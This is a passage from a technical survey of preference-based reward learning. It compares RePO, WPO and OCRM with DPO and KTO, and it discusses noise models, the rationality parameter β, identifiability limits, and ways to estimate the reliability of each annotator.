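| RePO | 36.6 | 55.1 | 27.1 | 60.1 |

RePO beats DPO in every comparison, by as much as 22 points. RePO_det, which uses no information about the writer, achieves most of that gain. Adding the writer label raises the score by 1.7 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by at most half a point on Arena-Hard. KTO beats RePO on Arena-Hard, scoring 30.4 with the smaller model and 63.9 with the larger, but RePO has a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at both sizes.

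#### Mathematics

The next table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.7B | MATH, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.71 | 48.50 | 78.77 | 61.20 |
| DPO | 77.33 | 53.44 | 87.87 | 56.66 |
| KTO | 79.68 | 54.42 | 90.83 | 67.38 |
| RePO_det | 80.74 | 54.84 | 91.05 | 65.72 |
| RePO | 80.52 | 54.50 | 90.60 | 65.54 |

Here RePO_det is slightly ahead of RePO in every column, and KTO has the best result on MATH with the larger model. To check whether the differences were due to chance, Kim and colleagues reran each trained model five times with random sampling. KTO's lead on MATH at 4B grew to almost 3 points, 66.69 against 63.82, with standard deviations below 0.5. At that size KTO averaged higher than RePO on all five mathematics benchmarks. RePO and RePO_det stayed within 0.4 points of each other on GSM8K and MATH at both sizes.

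The table may overstate RePO's lead over DPO. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det. These ended up with a learning rate ten times that of every other method, so DPO and KTO may have trained too slowly. The paper also includes a second set of DPO results, in which the larger model scores 63.70 on MATH instead of 56.66. This reduces RePO's lead there from 8.9 points to 1.8.

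RePO_det can also use replies from a different model family, which divides text into different tokens and so cannot supply matching probabilities. Trained on the Qwen solutions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 21.3% of MATH problems with RePO_det, 19.5% with KTO and 13.5% with DPO. With RePO_det, the instruction-tuned version's score rose from 42.2% to 46.5% on MATH but fell from 82.0% to 80.4% on GSM8K.

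#### Unfinished solutions

In a further test, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added 31,500 pairs in which the complete solution is preferred to the shortened one. These pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score with the smaller model from 72.55 to 77.71, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.52 to 80.29. The researchers conclude that regret already includes people's preference for finished reasoning, which DPO has to learn from examples.

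Other explanations fit equally well. RePO already gives extra weight to the final tokens, the part that these pairs train. The new pairs also made the dataset 50% larger, which would help any method whose learning rate was too low. Adding 31,500 ordinary pairs instead would have distinguished these explanations. Because a fixed rule produced the labels, the test also cannot show how people judge unfinished solutions.

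#### How much the policy label was worth

These results offer little support for recording the writer's probabilities. The mathematics data came from one model, so there were no different writers to distinguish, and the label made no visible difference. The chat data came from four models, and the label helped somewhat on one benchmark. This roughly matches the robot-arm results of Cho and colleagues, where replacing real labels with pseudo-labels did far more harm on data from several policies. But the chat gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs.

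A useful control would keep the chat data but match each reply with the probabilities of a model that didn't write it. If RePO did just as well, the benefit would come from changing how much influence each pair has, not from knowing which model wrote each reply.

### Giving more weight to familiar replies

Zhou and colleagues take the labels at face value and change how much each pair counts. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), favours pairs that the current model could have written itself. They imagine drawing pairs of replies from the current model, keeping a pair only if it already appears in the dataset, and running DPO on what remains. Each pair would then turn up in proportion to the probability that the current model writes both replies. There is no need to draw anything, because multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that probability has the same effect:

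WPO loss = w(x, y⁺) · w(x, y⁻) · DPO loss, with w(x, y) = π_θ(y | x)

The software treats the weights as constants when it updates the network, so the model cannot lower its loss by making the weights smaller.

The probability of a long reply is tiny, so in practice w is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. If w is 0.6 for both replies in a pair, the pair has a weight of 0.36. If w is 0.2 for both, the pair has a weight of 0.04 and counts a ninth as much.

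This weighting still penalises open-ended prompts. When two next words are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so even a reply the model wrote itself gets a low weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, which is Σ π_θ(v)² over all possible tokens v. With two equally likely words, that average is also 0.5, so the weight is 1.

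They compared WPO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The mixed data contained replies from the starting model and from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored them. Each number is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' replies | Mistral 7B | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Other models' replies | Llama 3 8B | 28.2 | 33.8 |
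| Mixed | Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Mixed | Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Weighting helped in all four settings. Without the correction for open-ended prompts, the first WPO result falls from 24.4 to 22.0, which is still above DPO. With the same model, adding the weights to KTO raised its score from 14.9 to 21.1. Changing the data made a much larger difference than weighting it. However, GPT-4 Turbo both helped to choose the mixed data and judges the benchmark, so part of that gain may come from learning to produce the kind of response it scores highly.

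Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected reply worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the probability of the preferred reply was usually worse than plain DPO. This makes sense if a model gains most from learning to avoid mistakes it actually makes. Good replies from a stronger model can still be useful examples, even if the current model would rarely write them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully make up for a lack of replies from the current model. But a model's own replies aren't always better training data. Mistral 7B did slightly better with other models' replies than with its own, which were of lower quality.

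#### Why the original writer's probabilities matter here

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that WPO's weight is only half of the correct one. Suppose an old model wrote reply A 80 times and reply B 20 times, and the current model would write each half the time. Multiplying by the current probabilities gives totals of 40 and 10, so A still counts four times as much as B. Dividing by the old probabilities as well gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5, and both totals become 50. For a pair, the correct weight is

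w = [π_now(y⁺) · π_now(y⁻)] / [π_old(y⁺) · π_old(y⁻)]

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. WPO leaves out the denominator, which is harmless only if the old model was equally likely to write every possible reply.

Ackermann and colleagues use this weight to retrain a reward model as the policy changes, without new replies or labels. Their argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match people's judgements on every reply. Ordinary training makes such a model accurate on the old policy's replies, and even unlimited data from that policy would not change this. The correction makes the model accurate on the current policy's replies instead.

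They compared this method, called OCRM, with DPO, WPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training a policy on a reward model's scores. A large reward model, instead of people, labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The figures are percentage win rates against the datasets' reference replies.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
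| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

For Pythia 6.9B, a related algorithm called GRPO replaced PPO. OCRM has the best result in every row. WPO beats DPO in three rows and loses to it in three, a weaker result than its own paper reports. Only the first row averages several training runs.

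It is doubtful how much of OCRM's lead comes from the weights. Exact weights vary so much between pairs that a few pairs can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. That alone reduces a ratio of one million between two weights to 1.014, so the pairs count almost equally. OCRM also penalizes moving away from the previous stage's policy instead of the original reference policy. In a separate single run on summaries, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty scored 67.5%, and OCRM scored 68.6% with two stages of training and 71.7% with three. The new penalty therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

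OCRM needs the old model's probability for every reply in the training data. PPL and RePO use the same probabilities as a policy label, but OCRM uses them only to work out which replies the dataset contains too often, which makes sense even if raters don't know or care who wrote the text. These probabilities are unavailable for much public data. For example, a developer who downloads replies written by GPT-4 usually cannot obtain the probabilities GPT-4 gave them. WPO needs only the current model's probabilities, which are always available.

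## What random answers reveal about a reward

Designers use the logistic choice model mainly to keep a single mistaken answer from ruling out the true reward. But if people's mistakes follow the model, those mistakes contain information that perfect answers would lack.

Suppose a person compares a 20-minute taxi trip with a 21-minute trip and then with a 22-minute trip, and each minute costs 1. A perfectly consistent person picks the 20-minute trip every time. These answers put the trips in order, but they would be the same if the last trip had taken an hour. A person with β = 1 picks the 20-minute trip 73% of the time in the first comparison and 88% of the time in the second. Solving the logistic formula for the score difference gives

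score(A) − score(B) = (1/β) · log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of answers that favour A. With β = 1, a share of 73% implies a difference of 1, and a share of 88% implies a difference of 2. The person wavers less over the second pair, and this shows that its gap is twice as large.

### What unlimited answers leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would still fit people's answers if the learner had unlimited answers. They assume that people judge by the sum of rewards, and that the learner knows β, the discount factor and the form of the noise. The rewards of steps that never occur always stay unknown. The table lists what else stays unknown.

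| What the person compares | Noise | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Logistic | Nothing else |
| Whole runs | Logistic | How the reward is spread over a run |
| Clips of any length | None | The scale and, in some tasks, the relative sizes |
| Gambles between whole runs | None | The scale, and how the reward is spread over a run |

The unknown in the second row is usually harmless. Without discounting, adding 5 to a taxi's reward for reaching a junction and subtracting 5 for leaving it changes the rewards of single steps but not the total for the trip. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out, noisy comparisons of whole runs therefore determine the optimal policy if the person can see everything that affects the reward.

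The third row shows that consistent answers can reveal sizes in some tasks. If a consistent person prefers a 5-minute delay to a scraped door, and a scraped door to a 7-minute delay, then they consider the scrape as bad as a delay of between 5 and 7 minutes. This only works if the clips combine rewards in enough different ways. Gambles reveal sizes more systematically. If a person is indifferent between a certain 21-minute trip and a coin toss between 20 and 22 minutes, the difference in reward between 20 and 21 minutes must equal the difference between 21 and 22. The designer can learn this even if the person makes no mistakes.

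### When an order is not enough

To find the best of several replies to one prompt, a developer needs only their order, not how much better one is than another, so noise in the answers just makes the task harder. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recovers an order from noisy answers by scoring each reply on the share of its comparisons it wins.

The sizes of rewards matter when an action can have different outcomes. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, which makes it the better choice, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, which makes it the worse one. In both cases, a consistent person who judges by partial return prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss, so no number of these answers can reveal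 which action is better.

Logistic noise solves this problem in principle, because the share of people who prefer the win depends on the size of the prize. But with β = 1, a person mistakenly prefers the safe clip to the winning one only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9, so a designer would need a huge number of answers to notice the difference. More noise would help. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 1 takes about 1/[β² · p(1 − p)] answers, which for a gap of 10 works out as follows.

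| β | Share choosing the better clip | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 510 |
| 0.24 | 91.7% | 230 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

People reveal little about the size of a reward gap if they are very noisy, because their answers barely depend on it, or very consistent, because they almost never make the mistakes that would show it. With consistent people, a designer can split a large gap into smaller ones by adding clips of intermediate value. At β = 1, measuring a gap of 10 as five gaps of 2 takes only about 240 answers in total. But the example has only three possible outcomes, so it has no intermediate clips.

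Knowing only the order of the rewards may also not be enough in a task without chance. Suppose an agent can end a task immediately for a reward of −10 or take two more steps to finish it. If each step's reward is −4, the longer route totals −8 and is better, but if each step's reward is −6, it totals −12 and is worse. A consistent person who compares single steps prefers the step to the −10 in both cases, so the answers are again the same.

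#### Where noise does not help

Noise in people's choices reveals the gap between the reward for a step and the −10 for ending the task, but even that may not be enough to tell which option is better. When each step gives −4, the gap is 6. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes ending the task worth −13 and each step worth −7. The gap is still 6, so noisy people choose each option exactly as often as before. But the longer route now totals −14, so ending the task immediately has become the better choice.

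This is the same unknown constant that ruined the policy learned from the first round of delivery data. Skalse and colleagues avoid it in the first row of their table by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths, including an empty clip worth 0. Knox and colleagues assume clips of equal length, which is closer to how most developers collect answers.

Knox and colleagues also show that single-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor, because they contain no later rewards to discount. Yet the discount factor can change which choice is better. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or 6 one step later. The later reward is worth 5.4 with a discount factor of 0.9, so waiting is better, but only 4.8 with a discount factor of 0.8, so waiting is worse.

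#### Why regret needs only an order

If people judge by regret, their answers determine the optimal policies with or without noise. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips at the top of a person's ranking show which actions are optimal in each state. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter, as long as the person chooses the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

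In the example with the prize, a person who judges by regret prefers the risky clip to the safe one when the prize is 11, even if the risky clip shows a loss. When the prize is 9, they prefer the safe clip, even if the risky one shows a win. A single consistent answer identifies the better action. But to give that answer, the person must weigh the odds and payoffs, which the learner would do if the person judged by partial return.

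The result also depends on people judging decisions and ignoring luck. Knox and colleagues note that the deterministic regret formula, which counts the actual outcome, has the same weakness as partial return in tasks where chance affects the outcome.

In simulations by Knox and colleagues on 100 grids, regret outperformed partial return whether the simulated answers were noisy or perfectly consistent. They consider it an "undesirable crutch" for a learning method to depend on human error having one exact form.

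### When the choice of β matters

Even unlimited comparisons cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. A designer who assumes β = 0.1 for everyone instead of 1 gets rewards ten times as large, but the optimal policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy, which removes the difference in scale.

The choice of β starts to matter when the designer also fixes or penalises the scale of the reward. Suppose a reward network can only give each clip a score between −1 and 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 2, so with β = 1 the model can never predict that more than about 88% of answers will favour one clip, however easy the comparison is.

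Regularisation, which penalises large network weights to prevent overfitting, has the same effect, but milder. With β = 0.1, the gaps must be ten times as large to fit the same answers. A penalty on the square of the gap would then be 100 times as large, and the network would learn smaller gaps than those that best fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues used a squared penalty on the weights, so their choice of β could have affected what the network learned.

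In Bayesian learning, β determines how quickly the learner becomes confident. Suppose clip A is either better than clip B by 1 or worse by 1, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. After three answers for A and one for B, a learner that assumes β = 1 is 88% sure that A is better. A learner that assumes β = 5 is 99.995% sure after the same four answers. If people are less consistent than the learner assumes, it will reach conclusions too early.

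The scale of the reward also matters in language model training, because training penalizes moving away from the reference policy. In the earlier DPO example, a reply with a reward of 1 rose in probability from 0.2 to 0.405. If the developer had assumed β = 0.5, the same answers would have implied a reward of 2, and the probability would have risen to 0.65. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the scale stops mattering if developers fix a limit on how far the policy may move instead of the weight of the penalty.

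Assuming a single β causes the most trouble when consistency differs between people or queries, because no single rescaling of the reward can correct the error. Suppose a careful annotator has a β of 2 and a careless one has a β of 0.5, and they label different pairs of clips that all have a true gap of 1. The careful annotator picks the better clip 88% of the time and the careless one 62%. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 and 0.5, so the gap it infers for the careful annotator's pairs is four times as large, even though the true gaps are equal. Some methods avoid this by estimating β separately for each person or query.

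### If the noise has another shape

Converting shares into sizes also depends on the shape of the noise. One alternative to the logistic model comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed that the errors in people's perceptions follow a normal distribution. Economists call the resulting choice model probit. Another is the model of Christiano and colleagues, in which people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the logistic formula:

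P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · logistic(score difference) + 0.05

The next table shows how often people would choose the better clip under each model. The number after each arrow is the difference a learner would infer if it assumed the plain logistic model with β = 1. The spread of the normal errors is set to match the logistic model at a difference of 1.

| True difference | Logistic | Normal errors | 10% random answers |
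|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% → 1 | 73.1% → 1 | 70.8% → 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% → 2 | 89.1% → 2.10 | 84.3% → 1.68 |
| 3 | 95.3% → 3 | 96.8% → 3.40 | 90.7% → 2.28 |
| 5 | 99.3% → 5 | 99.9% → 6.87 | 94.4% → 2.82 |

Normal and logistic errors are almost indistinguishable when the difference in reward is small. As the difference grows, mistakes become rare much faster with normal errors. At a difference of 5, people make about one mistake in 1,000 answers with normal errors and about seven with logistic ones. A designer would need many answers to easy queries to tell which model is right.

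Random answers have the opposite effect: they make large differences look smaller. However much better one clip is, people choose it at most 95% of the time, so the learner never infers a difference above 2.94. Rescaling cannot fix this, because multiplying every inferred difference by 1.13 would restore the first row to 1, but the true difference of 3 would still appear as 2.58.

This distortion can change which action looks best. Suppose the learner can take a guaranteed gain of 1 or gamble on a gain of 3. The gamble is worth taking if it succeeds more than a third of the time. With the distorted values of 0.89 and 2.28, the learner gambles only if the chance of success is above 39%, so it chooses wrongly when that chance is between a third and 39%.

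Modelling random answers when people give none is also a mistake. If people follow the plain logistic model, they choose a clip whose reward is higher by 3 about 95.3% of the time. Under a model with 10% random answers, that share can't exceed 95%, so without regularisation the learner's estimate of the reward gap grows without limit.

Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10% as the share of random answers. Including such a constant share did not improve predictions of Knox and colleagues' delivery data, but they had already excluded anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep. That is the kind of mistake on an easy query that the random share is meant to explain, so their result is weak evidence about data from less carefully screened annotators.

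#### Learning the shape from the answers

Comparing three clips can show that the noise model is wrong. Suppose clips A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. When 10% of answers are random, the plain logistic learner infers a gap of 1.68 between A and B and 0.89 between B and C, which add up to 2.57. But the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.28, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

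Kallus uses the requirement that reward gaps add up to learn a policy without assuming a shape for the noise. The probability of choosing a reply can be any increasing function of the reward difference, with logistic and probit as special cases. If there are at least three possible replies and the comparisons are varied enough, the answers determine the rewards up to an overall scale and a constant for each prompt. This is enough to find the best policy if developers fix how far it may move from the reference policy.

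The simplest version of the method finds the best-fitting rising curve to the answers for each candidate policy, then keeps the policy with the best fit. Kallus proves that, under technical conditions, this approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but warns that the optimisation can be difficult. A second version therefore estimates the curve separately by smoothing the answers. Kallus describes the experiments, on synthetic data and on UltraFeedback with Qwen3 models, as proofs of concept.

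The method still assumes that one curve applies to every person and every query, so it doesn't help when some annotators are careful and others are careless. It also cannot recover the sizes of reward differences from perfectly consistent answers, because the curve then jumps from 0 to 1 at a difference of zero and is flat everywhere else.

### Does bounded rationality justify the logistic model?

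The maximum-entropy defence of the logistic model by Jeon and colleagues builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each option c a probability proportional to

exp(β · r(c))

where β takes whatever value produces the required shortfall. With two options, this is the logistic choice model.

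Suppose the better of two clips is worth 1 unit more than the other. A person who picks it 73% of the time loses 1 unit of value in the other 27% of cases, so ε is 0.27 and β is 1. If ε falls to 0.12, β rises to 2. When ε is 0.5, the person is choosing at random and β is 0. When ε is above 0.5, the person picks the worse clip more often and β is negative.

The entropy principle is needed to determine the probability of each choice when a person has many options, such as all the routes they could demonstrate to a robot. It adds nothing when they compare two clips, because the average shortfall already determines the probability of each answer. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the logistic formula with some value of β, so the formula is testable only if the designer assumes that β is the same across queries.

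The derivation doesn't support that assumption. If the person's average shortfall stays at 0.27 when the gap grows to 10, they must pick the better clip 97.3% of the time, which implies a β of 0.36 instead of 1. With a gap of 0.5, they would have to pick the worse clip more than half the time to have the same shortfall. So bounded rationality gives a reason to expect exponential choice probabilities within one set of options, but not to use one β for a whole dataset.

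### Separating mistakes from wishes

Every noise model so far assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot confirm this. They describe a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors.

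Suppose a person always chooses the clip that ends at junction J2 over the one that ends at J1. At least three explanations fit:

- The person wants J2 and chooses what they want.
- The person wants J1 and always chooses the opposite of what they want.
- The person doesn't care, and chooses J2 out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every possible behaviour, given a suitable planner (a model of how the person turns a reward into choices). Asking more questions doesn't help, because different pairs of reward and planner can predict the same answers to all of them. The logistic model has the same problem. It predicts that the person chooses the first clip 73% of the time if that clip's reward is 1 higher than the second's and β = 1, but also if it is 1 lower and β = −1.

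Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to conclude that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the agent's loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help much here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the person's wishes and their way of choosing adds only a few symbols to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third may be simpler than the truth, because it needs no description of what the person wants. A realistic account of human bias would be long, because it would have to explain details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price people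 will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about reversed wishes is strong, because reversing the true explanation adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, but they support this with informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language but concede that nobody has settled what makes one reasonable.

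People can still judge what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which wishes are plausible and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. In the logistic model, one such assumption is that β is positive, which means that people choose the better clip more often than the worse one. This rules out the explanation in which their wishes are reversed. Knox and colleagues' regret proof needs the same assumption.

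A stronger assumption can also determine the size of β. If a designer assumes that a passenger loses 1 unit of reward for every extra minute, and the passenger chooses a 20-minute trip over a 21-minute trip 73% of the time, then β is 1. Knox and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they excluded people who preferred hitting a sheep. They attributed this to inattention or misunderstanding rather than a real preference, which was reasonable because they had set the rewards themselves. In most applications, the designer knows the right answer to only a few easy queries and has to assume that people are just as consistent on the difficult ones.

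A positive β does not account for systematic errors. If people reliably favour one kind of reply for a bad reason, the learner will treat that bias as part of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider the assumption of random error around rational choice too strong and the assumption of simplicity too weak, and they suggest looking for an assumption in between.

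## Estimating how noisy each answer is

Assuming the same β for everyone can change what the taxi learns to do. Suppose the careful annotator from the earlier example (β = 2) compares clips that differ only in how smoothly the taxi brakes, and the careless one (β = 0.5) compares clips that differ only in how long passengers wait. If the true reward for an improvement in either is 1, a reward learned with β = 1 for both annotators gives 2 for smoother braking and 0.5 for a shorter wait. A taxi trained on the learned reward would give up three improvements in waiting for one in braking, because this raises the learned reward by 0.5, even though it lowers the true reward by 2.

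Dividing each inferred difference by the annotator's β would correct the error, but the designer cannot infer β from these answers alone. The designer needs extra information, such as feedback on a task whose reward is known, several people's answers to the same queries, or outside evidence that a particular answer is unreliable.

### Calibrating on a known reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) estimates a separate β for each type of feedback. Besides comparisons, it studies demonstrations, where the person steers the robot, and emergency stops, where the person sees a planned route and chooses when to halt it. Steering a robot can be much harder than comparing two clips, so the same person may have a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons.

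They find β in a calibration step. They tell the person which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable:

estimated β = the β that maximises Σ log P(choice | known reward, β)

In the simulations, the learner first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. It then used that estimate to interpret five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward.

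The task was to cross a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the reward assigned one number to each colour. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of these four numbers, so the learner could not make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. They scored each learned reward by the policy it led to, where 0 means as good as the best policy and 1 means no better than random. When the simulated person was noisy, the fitted β gave much better policies than β = 1 for all three types of feedback, and did about as well as the true β.

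#### Why guessing too high does more harm

When the simulated person was more consistent than β = 1 implies, the default barely affected the policy. Assuming too low a β only makes the learner less certain, so it averages over more possible rewards, and the average often still leads to good behaviour. If the assumed β is too high, the learner becomes confident too early, and with only five answers, it has few others to outweigh a noisy person's mistakes.

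Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe with a person who never errs, because the true reward then always fits the answers best. That reasoning holds only at β = 0 and in the limit of infinite β. At any β in between, a correct choice is more probable under a reward that puts the two options 2 apart than under one that puts them 1 apart, even if the true gap is 1. In their results, underestimating β made the learned rewards less accurate but left the policy about as good, which fits this objection.

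Underestimating β can also cause problems when the software chooses what kind of feedback to request. For a simulated person whose β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, using the correct values mattered most for choosing what to ask.

#### Biased people and real people

A fitted β can partly make up for errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mostly about the best moment of a run, or who were too optimistic. For demonstrations, fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. When the first two were combined, the policy's shortfall was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases. Optimism was harder because an optimist's estimated β changed a lot from one reward to another, so a β calibrated on one reward was a poor fit for the next.

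They then tested seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. They deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to handle. Fitting β on four rewards helped the learner infer the fifth more accurately from demonstrations, and it helped even more when the software could choose between comparisons and demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered them almost perfectly.

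The study used real annotators, but its baseline fixed β at 1 instead of tuning it. The researchers also gave participants the rewards to pursue, so the study measured how well they carried out an assigned goal, not how consistently they expressed their own. Its clearest gain from fitting a single type of feedback was for steering a robot, not for answering preference queries.

### Estimating β for each person

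An annotator may be an expert on news and a novice on medicine. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let β depend on both the teacher and the query. They simulated four teachers, each with a high β in one part of a task and a lower β elsewhere. The learner was PEBBLE, which Cho and colleagues later compared with PPL. The table shows the final reward per episode, with standard deviations over five runs.

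| Task | Random teacher | Teacher with the highest β for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Walking | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain is large in walking, but in balancing it is less than two standard errors and could be chance. In both tasks the improvement is in the policy and comes from getting better answers rather than from interpreting them better. The software was also given every teacher's β in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede is impossible with real people. Their early attempts to infer β suggested that this would be hard. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a procedure for estimating each teacher's β, which *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had still assumed was known.

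#### When several people judge the same things

Estimation is possible when annotators answer the same questions. If both taxi annotators had judged the braking clips, the first would have picked the smoother clip 88% of the time and the second 62%. The log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so the first annotator's β must be four times the second's, regardless of how much smooth braking is worth.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this to estimate a reward for every item and a β for every worker together. Their β runs from −1 to 1, so it also covers workers who tend to pick the worse item. The algorithm alternates between two steps. Holding the rewards fixed, it updates each worker's β:

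β = Σ d / (2 · Σ κ d²)

Here d is the current reward of the item the worker chose minus that of the item they rejected. The number κ is 1/4 when β · d is zero and shrinks as β · d moves away from zero. The second step holds every β fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards.

For example, suppose a worker judges four pairs with a gap of 1 and gets three right. The sum of d is 3 − 1 = 2. With κ at 1/4, the first update gives β = 1, the second gives 1.08, and further updates settle at 1.10, the log-odds of being right 75% of the time. The algorithm then rescales the rewards and the β values together. Because β can be negative, the method also needs a normative assumption, for instance that most workers try to pick the better item.

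The researchers tested this on answers from real crowdworkers and checked the learned rankings against people's actual ages and standard reading levels. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked in the right order.

| Question | Same β for everyone | A β for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Which face is older? (250,249 answers) | 79.01 | 79.21 |
| Which passage is harder to read? (11,763 answers) | 68.04 | 69.59 |

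The gain on the faces is one pair in 500. The creators of that dataset had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap, which may have left little to correct. An older method, CrowdBT, did slightly better on the passages, with 70.02%. It assumes that each worker reports the opposite of the usual answer at some fixed rate. Modelling workers gave a large advantage only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. The ordinary model has no reliability setting to tune. The researchers trained no policy, so all the gains are in the learned scores.

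#### Generous raters and decisive raters

Ratings of chatbot replies show a similar pattern. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used scores from 0 to 100 given by 1,394 real people in PRISM, a public dataset. For each person Raj fits a line from the reward model's score to the person's rating:

rating = slope · reward + offset

In a comparison, the offset cancels and the slope multiplies the score difference, as β does. Because most people gave few ratings, Raj pulls each person's estimates towards the average. The weight on the person's own slope is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much slopes vary between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the person's own slope gets a weight of one quarter and the average slope gets three quarters.

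This reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, compared with a baseline that fitted one line to everybody. The reward model still picked the preferred reply 68.34% of the time, because a rising line never changes the order of two scores. Much of the improvement remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. That part comes from learning how generous each rater is, and it would disappear in a preference query.

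On held-out pairs, the average logistic loss fell by 5.7%, but the loss on the median pair hardly changed. The gain came from a minority of unusual raters. Raj also reports that policy training collapsed with the original scores but not with the adjusted ones, though an automatic judge, rather than people, scored the result.

#### Unreliable or just different

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), Liu and colleagues object that a single number per person cannot vary with the topic or setting. They replace it with a function of information about the annotator's context.

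A more basic difficulty is that these methods detect unreliable people partly by how often they disagree with others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, assumes that conflicting labels are imperfect reports of one true preference. Someone who always prefers short replies will then look unreliable in a group that prefers long ones, even though their choices are consistent.

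*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests comparing each annotator's answers with their own answers to the same question instead. Designers would repeat the question later and with a different wording or order, then multiply the annotator's loss by a score for how consistent the answers are. This avoids penalising people for having minority tastes, but it doesn't detect someone who makes the same mistake every time.

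### Lowering β for answers that look biased

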